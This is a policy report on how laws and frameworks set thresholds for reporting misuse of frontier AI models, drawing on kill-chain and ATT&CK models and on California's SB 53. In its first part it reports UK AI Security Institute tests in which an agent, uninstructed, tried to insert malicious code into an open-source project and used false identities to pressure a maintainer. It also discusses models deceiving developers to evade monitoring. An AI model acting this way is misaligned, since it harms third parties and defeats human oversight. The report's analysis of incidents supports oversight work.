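# Incident reporting thresholds for misuse of frontier AI models

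## What counts as misuse, an incident and a report

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at the current limit of what such models can do. Its provider is the company that runs it and offers it to users through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Some people use the model to commit fraud, write malware or plan attacks. A provider that finds them can close their accounts, warn the intended victims, go to the police or notify a government body. The provider can often choose what to do, but California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report certain events.

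A reporting threshold is the set of conditions an event must meet before a report is due. Lawmakers have to set it high enough that the authority doesn't receive a very large number of reports about suspicious chats, but low enough that reports arrive before the damage is done. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power face the same trade-off. Misuse of AI models has the added difficulty that the preparation may happen on the provider's systems while the harm happens elsewhere.

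### Misuse and control incidents

Misuse is the use of a model by a person or group to cause harm or prepare to cause it. The model may work exactly as its provider built it to. It is a different kind of event when an AI agent, a system that runs tools and carries out steps itself, goes beyond the task its operator gave it. Three American federal agencies issued guidance on such agents on 16 October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; CISA, the civilian agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection; and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general. According to ExecutiveGov's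 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term in official communications.

The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures meant to limit the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" excludes any action that the operator or "any adversarial source" directed. A footnote gives the examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and a backdoor that someone has deliberately built into the model. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident.

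Under this definition, a user who orders an agent to break into a company's network commits misuse, no matter how much damage follows. This is true whether the user counts as the agent's operator or as an adversary, because the agent is following instructions either way.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, found 19 actions outside the limits of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts one case in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the providers' safeguards, so the figures are weak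 evidence of how often commercial products do this. But nobody had told the agent to approach the maintainer. If a criminal had given it that plan, the event would have been misuse, even though the code and the false identities could have looked just the same to the maintainer.

The classification therefore depends on who directed the action, which a victim usually cannot find out because the evidence is in the instructions the agent received. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the exclusion of adversary-directed actions as a blind spot for the affected organisations. The criticism is fair with regard to notifying victims, because a company with malicious code in its systems needs to know about it regardless of who directed the agent. It is a weaker argument against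 keeping the categories separate, because the investigations differ. Investigators of a control incident have to work out why the agent left its task and whether containment will hold next time, while investigators of misuse have to find the person who directed the agent.

AI systems can also be the target of an attack. NIST's general definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. In misuse, the model is the attacker's tool. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) similarly distinguishes incidents in which AI is the victim or target from those in which an attacker uses it to deceive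 people, for instance by making phishing more convincing. Misuse often leads to a cybersecurity incident at the victim organisation, which is then the one with a breach to report.

Some events will combine instructed and uninstructed actions. An attacker might instruct an agent to steal from one firm, and the agent might break into that firm's supplier on its own initiative. The footnote on instructed actions settles how to classify the theft, but whether it applies to the break-in is unclear.

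The distinction affects who receives a report. According to the summary of the practices in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should first meet their legal duties, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The voluntary channel is for actions an AI takes without instruction, so it gives little direction to a provider that catches a human attacker. NIST may fill this gap with a planned update to its core guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

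### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Whether anyone directed an event is one matter; whether it hurt anybody is another. The most widely used vocabulary for harm comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. For the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

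- injury to a person or damage to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes the difference between incidents and hazards as one between actual and potential harm.

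Misuse can be either an incident or a hazard. Perset and Aranda specify that "use" includes intentional misuse, and they count financial loss as harm to property. If a fraudster uses a model to write letters to pensioners and a pensioner pays, that is an incident. It is a hazard if the provider closes the account while the letters are still drafts.

The OECD paper classes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. The American agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. A control incident involves a loss of control and need not affect any outside party. Investigators found no harm from the attempt on the open-source project, so under the OECD's terms it is most naturally a hazard and a near miss, but under the American terms it looks like a full control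 incident because the agent had already gone beyond its limits. Two authorities could therefore count the same events correctly and arrive at different totals. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 had already discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The OECD paper sets a higher bar for a serious incident than for an ordinary one across each type of harm. It requires, for example, death or serious damage to health, or a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. Perset and Aranda add that an accumulation of smaller incidents can amount to a serious one, which is why their wording includes a "series of events". This aggregation matters for misuse because a fraud may consist of thousands of losses, each too small to interest a national authority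 by itself.

A duty to report incidents applies only after harm has occurred. If lawmakers attach the duty to some class of hazards, they create a pre-harm trigger and gain a chance to act in time, but the minimum threshold for reporting is vague. Many conversations about chemistry or network security could plausibly contribute to harm in the wrong hands, and a provider cannot report them all, so a workable pre-harm trigger needs a narrower test than plausibility. The OECD paper does not set one, because it creates no duty to report and leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

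### Sharing, reporting and response

The word "report" covers several activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three of them by timing, direction and purpose. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
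|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Oversight by the authority | Containment and repair |

A provider that bans a fraudster is responding to misuse, and if it passes the fraudster's methods to a rival company, as the Forum's members can do under a voluntary agreement, it is also sharing information. The Forum uses "incident reporting" only for a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The law usually requires this notice, though a company can also report voluntarily. A provider can do all three at once, but it can also respond and share information without ever reporting an incident.

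The Forum would keep most early warnings out of mandatory reports. It argues that not every anomaly, near miss or worrying signal will meet the threshold for a formal report, and that voluntary sharing is generally the better channel for the rest. It says broad definitions make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, while vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so their reports can't be compared. It also warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in an information-sharing forum can trigger a reporting duty.

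These are reasonable concerns, though they come from an organisation whose members would bear the duty. On the other side, Eurasia Review's commentary on the British tests argues that a near miss lets others learn without anyone first suffering the consequences. It proposes a short standard record of what happened, how someone detected it and what effects it had. A voluntary system can supply such records, and the American agencies have asked for them on that basis. But the company then decides which cases the government hears about, including those that reflect badly on its safeguards. In misuse cases, a provider may have good evidence of the preparation and none of the result, so a rule that leaves all precursors to voluntary channels could leave out most of what the provider knows.

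### The six parts of a threshold

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts reporting systems by seven features, including the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised and how the authority enforces the duty to report. A threshold within such a system has six parts: the event, its severity, the causal link to the model, the knowledge that starts the reporting period, the deadline and the recipient.

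An invented case shows how misuse, incidents and reports interact. Someone uses two accounts over three weeks to get a model's help writing a program that steals passwords. The provider notices and closes both accounts. Two months later, an intruder uses the program against a hospital, and the hospital's computers go down for a day.

The reportable event could be the requests to the model, the finished program, the break-in or the shutdown. Each choice gives a different date for when the event first becomes reportable, and the provider can see only the requests and perhaps the program. The rule must also specify whether activity on two accounts counts as one event or two.

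Severity is easier to measure in money lost or people affected than in damage to a reputation. Small differences in wording can also change how an event is classified. A day's outage at the hospital may well count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, and so as an incident under the OECD's definition. If the hospital recovers fully, the outage would not meet the OECD's test for serious infrastructure disruption, which also requires the disruption to be irreversible. A patient's death during the outage would qualify under a different category.

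The causal link is harder to establish. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad and would probably cover a program that the attacker later rewrote by hand. A stricter rule might require that the attack could not have happened without the model. Applying it would involve judging uplift, which is how much more harm the person could do with the model than without it. Under either rule, someone has to connect the code found at the hospital to the model's outputs, but the hospital has the code and the provider has the outputs, if it kept the records.

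A reporting deadline means little unless the rule says what starts the clock. It could be the event, the first suspicion, a reasonable belief or confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum refers only to a "defined window" after an incident, without saying when it starts. These moments can be months apart, as three cases from 2026 cited in TechRadar's commentary show. The cases involved companies' own agents acting without authority, not misuse. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one from May. These figures measure different intervals, to detection, notice and confirmation, but a thirty-day deadline counted from the event would have passed in all three cases. A deadline counted from detection would not have started running in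 the Philadelphia case until late September. Starting the clock at confirmation would also let a company delay its report by investigating slowly, or avoid it by not investigating at all.

The deadline limits how good the report can be. The Forum cautions that short deadlines will produce premature and unreliable reports if they require a finished analysis of causes. This objection concerns the required contents as much as the deadline. A provider can say within a day that it has closed two accounts and why, even if it needs a month to work out what the account holders achieved.

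Finally, what a report can achieve depends on who receives it. A regulator can look for patterns across companies, and the police can pursue the attacker. The hospital can change its passwords, which would help most in the invented case, but the provider may never have learned that the hospital was the target. A threshold that suits one recipient can also fail another. A quarterly summary may be enough for a body that studies trends but useless to anyone trying to stop an intrusion.

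Nobody in this example has all the facts, since the provider knows about the requests and when it acted, while the hospital knows about the damage. If the law requires a report once a model has contributed to serious harm, the provider may learn that a report is due only from the news or a police request, or may never learn. If the law instead requires a report when someone prepares an attack, the provider has the relevant facts but must judge which of many suspicious users would have gone on to hurt someone. A threshold works only if someone who must report can tell that an event has met it. For misuse, that depends on how much of an attack involves the model, and at what stage.

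## Models that divide an attack into stages

Computer security analysts borrowed the method of dividing attacks into stages from the armed forces, long before anyone used a language model in an attack. In American military doctrine, a kill chain is the series of steps for striking a target: find it, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage it and assess the result. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Network defenders applied the idea by looking for steps at which they could make an attacker fail.

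### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

The best-known version comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*, wrote for organisations that face well-funded intruders who come back for years in search of military or commercial secrets. They divided an intrusion into seven stages:

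1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder combines a remote-access program with code that exploits a flaw, and packs both into something a victim might open.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the victim, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, because of a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the program establishes itself so that the intruder can return.
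6. Command and control: the program contacts a server that the intruder runs, which gives the intruder remote access.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, typically copying data, sometimes altering it or blocking its use.

The intruder has to complete each stage to reach the next, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". The argument also relies on intruders coming back repeatedly. They reuse their tools because building everything anew would cost too much, so each blocked attempt gives defenders something to recognise next time.

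Lockheed Martin's experience in March 2009 illustrates this. On 3 March its analysts caught an email to five people that claimed to come from an employee of a professional association and carried an infected document. A similar email followed a day later. A third arrived on 23 March with a different sender and an unrelated subject, and it exploited a flaw unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders. But the intruder had reused the backdoor and one of the network addresses, and the defenders stopped all three attempts before the last stage. This is a single case that the company chose, and it can only include attempts the company noticed. It also qualifies the claim about breaking the chain, since breaking a stage ended each attempt but did not get rid of the intruder.

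Hutchins and colleagues criticised the usual practice of responding only after an intruder had got in. A defender who first notices an intrusion at command and control has to assume that the five earlier stages succeeded. A law that requires a report only after harm puts the authority that receives it in much the same position. Hutchins and colleagues also wanted analysts to study blocked attempts and work out what would have happened next, which is a reason to collect reports of near misses.

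Intruders normally carry out weaponisation on their own equipment, so Lockheed Martin's analysts couldn't observe it and had to reconstruct it from the attachments. If an intruder gets a model to do some of this work, the provider may have records of a stage that network defenders never see.

### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, started its ATT&CK catalogue in 2013 to record what intruders do once inside a Windows network. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique as a way of achieving that aim. Sub-techniques are more specific variants of techniques. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. The version for company networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's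 *Updates* (2026). That release also added AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics are "unordered", unlike the stages of the kill chain, and a single intrusion may not include all of them because attackers' goals change along the way. An intruder might steal a password, explore the network, find a better-protected system and go back to stealing passwords. MITRE regards the two models as complementary. Strom and colleagues consider the kill chain useful for understanding the overall process but too general to describe individual actions or match them to defences.

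The kill chain gives drafters of a reporting rule an obvious wording, such as "report anything that has reached delivery". ATT&CK describes conduct precisely but doesn't measure how far an attack has got. Its categories also depend on purpose. Deleting files to avoid detection falls under one tactic, and deleting them to destroy the victim's data under another. Someone who sees only a request for code that deletes files can't tell which tactic applies, or whether the user just wants to free up disk space.

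Strom and colleagues warn against raising an alert for every behaviour in the catalogue. Checking a computer's network settings, for example, is listed because intruders do it, but technicians do it all the time. Strom and colleagues suggest that keeping a record for analysts to consult later may be enough. Logging in with a valid account is also suspicious only in context. In 2011 Lockheed Martin nearly missed an intruder who was using legitimate credentials, because its security team first took the intruder for a new colleague, as Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) recounts. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since studied such "ambiguous techniques", and its *Blog Posts* describe a method that sets minimum data requirements and scores confidence in each detection.

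This suggests that a provider could keep records of ambiguous conduct and report it only when other evidence, such as a named victim, indicates misuse. If a rule made every listed technique reportable, most reports would be about technicians doing legitimate work.

The catalogue also changes. MITRE added a tactic called Impact in 2019 because the older ones focused on stealing information and didn't cover ransomware or other destructive attacks. In April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). A law that used these categories would have to specify a version, and anyone comparing counts of techniques across years has to check which names were in use.

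### Influence operations, fraud and biological weapons

Eric Hutchins, one of the designers of the original kill chain, later helped extend it to operations that target people. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) bases this version on the abuses that Meta's threat intelligence teams deal with, including espionage, political influence campaigns, scams and harassment. In the first four of its ten links, the people behind an operation acquire assets such as accounts and email addresses, disguise them, gather information, and coordinate and plan. In the other six, they may test a platform's defences and try to evade detection, they put out content indiscriminately or aim it at a chosen audience, they may take over other people's accounts, and they try to keep going after a platform has caught them.

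Nimmo and Hutchins's chain is longer than most because it starts earlier. They argue that an operation needs accounts, and probably a disguise for them, before it can conduct reconnaissance on social media. They acknowledge that not every platform can observe these first steps. They claim only that breaking one link can disrupt "at least part of the operation", though breaking many can disrupt it comprehensively.

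Not every operation uses every link. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for running fake accounts, set up a false news outlet called PeaceData and recruited real freelance journalists to write for it. Nimmo and Hutchins found no evidence that the operation posted indiscriminately or compromised anyone's accounts. A rule that required an operation to pass through every link in turn would have missed PeaceData.

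Influence operations also show why a threshold based on harm may never be met. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, carried out most of an operation without any measurable effect on an audience. It posted large amounts of political material, which typically attracted no engagement from outside the network. Nimmo and Hutchins include in their model only behaviour that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence, and leave out guesses about an operation's strategic goals. A similar reporting rule would cover fake accounts and coordinated posting, which a company can document, without requiring proof that anyone changed their vote.

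Nimmo and Hutchins also address a counting problem that any reporting rule will have. Persistent operators replace accounts that a platform removes, so it is hard to tell where one operation ends and the next begins. Nimmo and Hutchins treat an operation as new if it has changed most of the ways it acquires and disguises its assets. If a provider closes a fraudster's account and finds the same person back a week later on the same network address, it could use this test to decide whether this is a second event or a continuation of the first.

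*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage misuse lifecycle for fraud. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, derived it from UK fraud law and past incidents, and checked it with police and policy experts before using it to test how much models help with fraud. The table gives their approximate mapping of these stages to ATT&CK-style techniques, which they adapted from an existing list of malicious uses of language models.

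| Stage of the fraud | What the fraudster does | Corresponding uses of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | Chooses a method and victims, gathers tools | Strategic planning |
| Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance | Looks for a target's vulnerabilities | Reconnaissance, research on weaknesses, profiling of infrastructure |
| Falsification | Impersonates a person or organisation, forges profiles or documents | Social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people |
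| Engagement and execution | Contacts victims, builds trust, obtains money or data | Social engineering, activity after a compromise |
| Evasion | Adapts to avoid detection | Avoiding anomaly detection, adapting malicious code |
| Scaling | Reaches more victims through more channels | Development of tools and scripts |

Social engineering appears in two rows, so a provider that finds a user writing manipulative messages can't tell from the technique alone whether the user is still inventing a false identity or already talking to a victim.

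Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, fraud by false representation requires a dishonest and knowingly false or misleading statement intended to gain something or expose someone to loss. The victim doesn't have to lose anything, and the Act also covers possessing, making or supplying articles for use in fraud. Criminal law can therefore apply well before harm occurs, and it deals with the ambiguity of early conduct by requiring proof of intent. A provider deciding whether an incident meets a reporting threshold has to judge intent from the account's activity, without the months a court can take to establish it.

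Banks have a separate model, the *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which adapts ATT&CK to financial fraud that involves some digital technique. It has seven tactics, from reconnaissance to monetisation (Help Net Security, *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*). SecurityWeek describes two of them as specific to fraud: positioning, in which criminals collect or manipulate data inside a compromised account to prepare for the theft, and monetisation, in which they turn what they have compromised into usable value.

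Bergeron and colleagues include a technique only if the financial institution can see its effects during the incident, which makes their framework practical for banks. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to model providers, but the list of observable events would be different. For example, a provider may see only the letter that persuaded a customer to make a transfer, and not the transfer itself, which the bank can see.

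A common model divides a biological attack into four stages: planning, acquisition of materials and equipment, production and release. Almost all of the harm comes with release, and it could be far greater than in any fraud. Acquisition and production are physical work, so a provider would learn about them only if the user mentioned them or asked for help. At the planning stage, a would-be attacker's questions can resemble those of a student or a vaccine researcher. If a provider waited for confirmed harm, it would report only after people fell ill, when the report could still help doctors and investigators but couldn't prevent the exposure.

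### An extortion campaign against a hospital

The table uses an invented case to compare reports at different stages. A criminal group wants to steal a hospital's patient records, lock its computers and demand money, and it uses a model for some of the work. The stages follow the kill chain, except that the last is divided into three because an extortion campaign causes different kinds of harm at different times.

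| Stage | What has happened | Harm so far | What a report could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The group has chosen the hospital and gathered public information about it | None | The whole attack, if someone recognises the purpose and can identify the hospital |
| Weaponisation | The group has a working program and a convincing message to carry it | None | The whole attack, if the hospital or an agency that can warn hospitals learns of the method |
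| Delivery | The message has reached members of staff | None, apart from the time spent dealing with it | The break-in, if the hospital removes the message before anyone opens it |
| Exploitation | The program is running on one computer | One compromised computer | The spread to other systems |
| Installation | The group can return whenever it likes | A compromised system and the cost of cleaning it | Theft and disruption |
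| Command and control | The group is working inside the network | Loss of control over some systems, possibly access to records | Most of the theft and all of the locking |
| Theft | Copies of patient records have left the hospital | A loss of privacy that nobody can reverse | The locking of computers, and some misuse of the records if patients get a warning |
| Locking | Staff can't use the computers | Delayed treatment, perhaps injury or death | Further delay, payment, and attacks on other hospitals |
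| Demand and payment | The hospital has paid | Financial loss, on top of the rest | Attacks on other hospitals, and perhaps the loss of some of the money if the police can trace it |

In the OECD's terms, the campaign is a hazard while the group is still preparing and certainly an incident once patients' privacy or care suffers. People could disagree about the stages in between. None of Lockheed Martin's seven original stages corresponds exactly to the start of harm, because the company built the model to help defenders act, which didn't require classifying damage.

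The harms also become impossible to prevent at different times, so whether a report comes too late depends on which harm the lawmaker wants to prevent. A report that arrives after the theft is too late to protect the patients' privacy but may be in time to protect their treatment. One that arrives after the computers lock can still affect whether the hospital pays.

The stage also affects who can make the best use of a report. At reconnaissance, the provider might know the hospital's name and could warn it directly. At weaponisation, the provider might know a lot about the program but nothing about the target, so the report would be more useful to an agency that can alert every hospital. From exploitation onwards, the hospital has its own evidence, and the provider's records mainly help explain how the group got in and what it may try elsewhere.

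### Early and late thresholds

As an attack progresses, observers become more certain that it is an attack but can prevent less of the harm. Suppose that in one month 10,000 accounts ask a model questions that fit reconnaissance against a hospital. Most belong to patients, job applicants, suppliers and journalists, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack. The users of fifty of these accounts later get the model to produce a working intrusion program. Eight of them are attackers, and most of the other 42 are security professionals who test hospitals' defences with permission. The two remaining attackers buy their programs elsewhere. Five of the ten attackers eventually lock a hospital's computers.

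If the threshold is reconnaissance, the authority receives 10,000 reports, and 9,990 concern people who will not attack anyone. If the threshold is a working program, the authority receives 50 reports, of which 8 are correct, and misses two attackers. If the threshold is locked computers, the authority receives at most five reports, which are all correct but arrive too late to keep those hospitals running.

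Moving the threshold from the program back to reconnaissance catches two more attackers and gives earlier notice of the other eight, but it also adds 9,948 reports about other people. Each of those reports discloses part of someone's private conversation and takes up an investigator's time. An authority with ten analysts might well act faster on 50 reports than on 10,000, so the earlier threshold could give less warning in practice.

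The expected benefit of a report is roughly the probability that the user will cause harm, multiplied by the harm that can still be prevented and by the chance that the recipient acts in time. As an attack moves from stage to stage, the user becomes more likely to cause harm, but less of that harm can be prevented. The chance that the recipient acts in time usually falls too, because less time remains, although a report that names the target or the method is easier to act on. The expected benefit is often highest at a middle stage, but it depends heavily on severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a biological attack may easily justify a report to a national authority, while the same chance of a small fraud hardly does. If all types of misuse had to be reported at the same stage, some reports would therefore come too early and others too late.

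A user can show clear intent to attack even at an early stage. Asking for a hospital's staff list is reconnaissance whether or not the user says they intend to extort the hospital, but saying so makes their conduct much less ambiguous. A threshold can therefore combine an early stage with evidence of intent, such as a named victim, a draft ransom note or repeated attempts to get round refusals. This would remove many of the 9,990 mistaken reports. However, it works best against people who explain what they are doing, and a careful attacker will claim to be a security tester.

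### Attacks that do not follow the stages

Real attackers skip and repeat stages. An employee who already has a password doesn't need delivery or exploitation. An intruder may use the first compromised computer only as a base for attacking others, as Hutchins and colleagues recognised, and then go through several stages again. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires stages to occur in sequence, but it matters less for a rule that any one of several listed events can trigger, since theft by an employee would still count as theft.

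AI agents may also move through the stages much faster than people do. Hutchins and colleagues described intruders who needed "hands on the keyboard" once they were inside, and used three attempts by one adversary over seven months to illustrate how defences improve. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person between steps. If it gets from reconnaissance to theft in an afternoon, the records will be gone before even a one-day reporting deadline expires, whichever stage is the threshold. Exploitation, installation and command and control might follow one another within minutes, so choosing between them as the threshold would make no difference. An early threshold would then help the first victim only if the provider or the recipient of the report could act within hours. A later report could still help others the same group hasn't yet attacked.

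Criminals can also move quickly without AI. In a foreword to the fraud framework by Bergeron and colleagues, Dan Stiving, who heads a cybercrime and fraud intelligence team, writes that criminals probe defences together and can turn an isolated problem into a painful attack within hours. An AI agent could help a lone attacker get closer to that pace.

Making code easier to produce could also weaken the argument that defenders benefit when attackers come back. In 2009 Lockheed Martin recognised an intruder's third attempt partly because it reused a backdoor. If a model writes a different program for each attempt, a report that contains only the last program's fingerprint will be out of date almost immediately. A description of the attacker's behaviour should stay useful for longer, because attackers find it harder to change how they work than to change a file.

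Some misuse doesn't divide into stages. A person who gets a model to write a threatening message to a former partner needs one request and can send the result at once. In other cases the harm continues throughout. A romance fraudster may take money from one victim for months while building trust with the next, and in the lifecycle that Mai and colleagues use, evasion and scaling come after the stage at which victims start to pay. It makes little sense to ask which stage such a fraud has reached, and the number of victims or the amount of money lost within a set period would be a better measure, provided that the rule lets a company add small cases together. Where the output is itself illegal, as with sexual images of children, the relevant event is the request or the output, both of which occur on the provider's own systems.

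## What American laws require developers to report

Three American states require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to a government body. California enacted its law first, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing the same core template. California's definitions therefore largely determine which misuse a developer has to report under state law.

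California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then commissioned a working group on frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it, considered it much narrower than SB 1047. Lawmakers had also cut SB 53 back to meet opponents' objections, including by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm.

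### Who has to report

The duty to report falls on a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company that offers another firm's model through its own app isn't a frontier developer unless it has trained a model above that threshold itself. If an attacker uses that app, the only company with the account records may have no duty to report.

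SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but only a "large" one, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, can face a penalty for failing to do so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer has to report any "critical safety incident" that involves one of its frontier models. There are four kinds:

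- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.
- Harm results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

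Misuse enters mainly through catastrophic risk, which has its own definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. All the harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
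- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or its user

The California Legislature excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares isn't damage to property, so if a firm loses $2 billion of its market value after a break-in, that loss doesn't count toward the threshold.

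Another exclusion covers information a model provides if that information is also publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is a rough test of uplift. The working group had recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. But the test is hard to apply to a long conversation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a model can combine such information and guide the user through making one. In such a case, a developer could argue that every fact its model gave was already public, and an investigator could reply that nobody had published the combined instructions.

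SB 53 is less clear about how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialised. Suppose an attacker releases a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and ten people die. One could argue that the developer has to report this, because the risk was catastrophic and it led to harm. The more natural reading is that the risk materialises only when the harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

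The committee seems to have expected earlier reports in at least some cases. Its example of an incident that calls for urgent notice is a developer's discovery that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". That fits the definition badly, because an unused weapon hasn't yet injured anyone. The committee also hoped the system would let authorities deal with potential harms before they became catastrophes. A developer may report at that point, but the text doesn't appear to require it.

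### Misuse through stolen weights or deception

The category for stolen weights covers some misuse that causes far less harm. If a thief copies a model, runs it on his own computers and uses it in an attack that injures one person, the theft has arguably resulted in bodily injury, and the developer would have to report it. The same injury caused through a paid account would fall well short of the catastrophic threshold. However, a developer that knows about the theft may never learn of the injury, because it has little chance of observing what the thief does with the copy.

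Misuse is less likely to be reportable as loss of control. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but a model that does what its user asked seems to be under that user's control. A lawyer might argue that a user who defeats the safeguards has taken the model out of the developer's control. But that reading would make many cases of misuse reportable if they injured even one person, which is hard to reconcile with the much higher threshold for catastrophic risk.

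The deception category is the only one of the four that requires no harm, and it covers events on systems that the developer can monitor. The wording doesn't require the model to act on its own initiative, although the Legislature wrote it with the model's behaviour in mind. If an attacker tells an agent to disguise its work so that the developer's monitoring misses it, the agent has arguably used deception to subvert that monitoring. The developer would then have to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hiding work on a pathogen might meet that condition, but hiding a batch of phishing emails almost certainly wouldn't. A user who lies to the model, for instance by claiming to be a security tester, falls outside the category because the user is deceiving the model.

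### Cyberattacks directed by a person

The California Legislature set different tests for weapons and cyberattacks. The weapons clause covers a model that gives expert-level help, which assumes that a person is doing the rest. The cyberattack clause applies only if the model itself engages in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It therefore doesn't cover a model that writes malware for a criminal to use, however much damage follows.

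On the most natural reading, the clause also excludes an attack that a person directs closely. A gang that chooses a victim, gives an agent one task at a time and checks each result is supervising the agent. The same condition about supervision applies to extortion and theft, so a fraudster who reads a model's letters and sends them himself hasn't caused a reportable event either.

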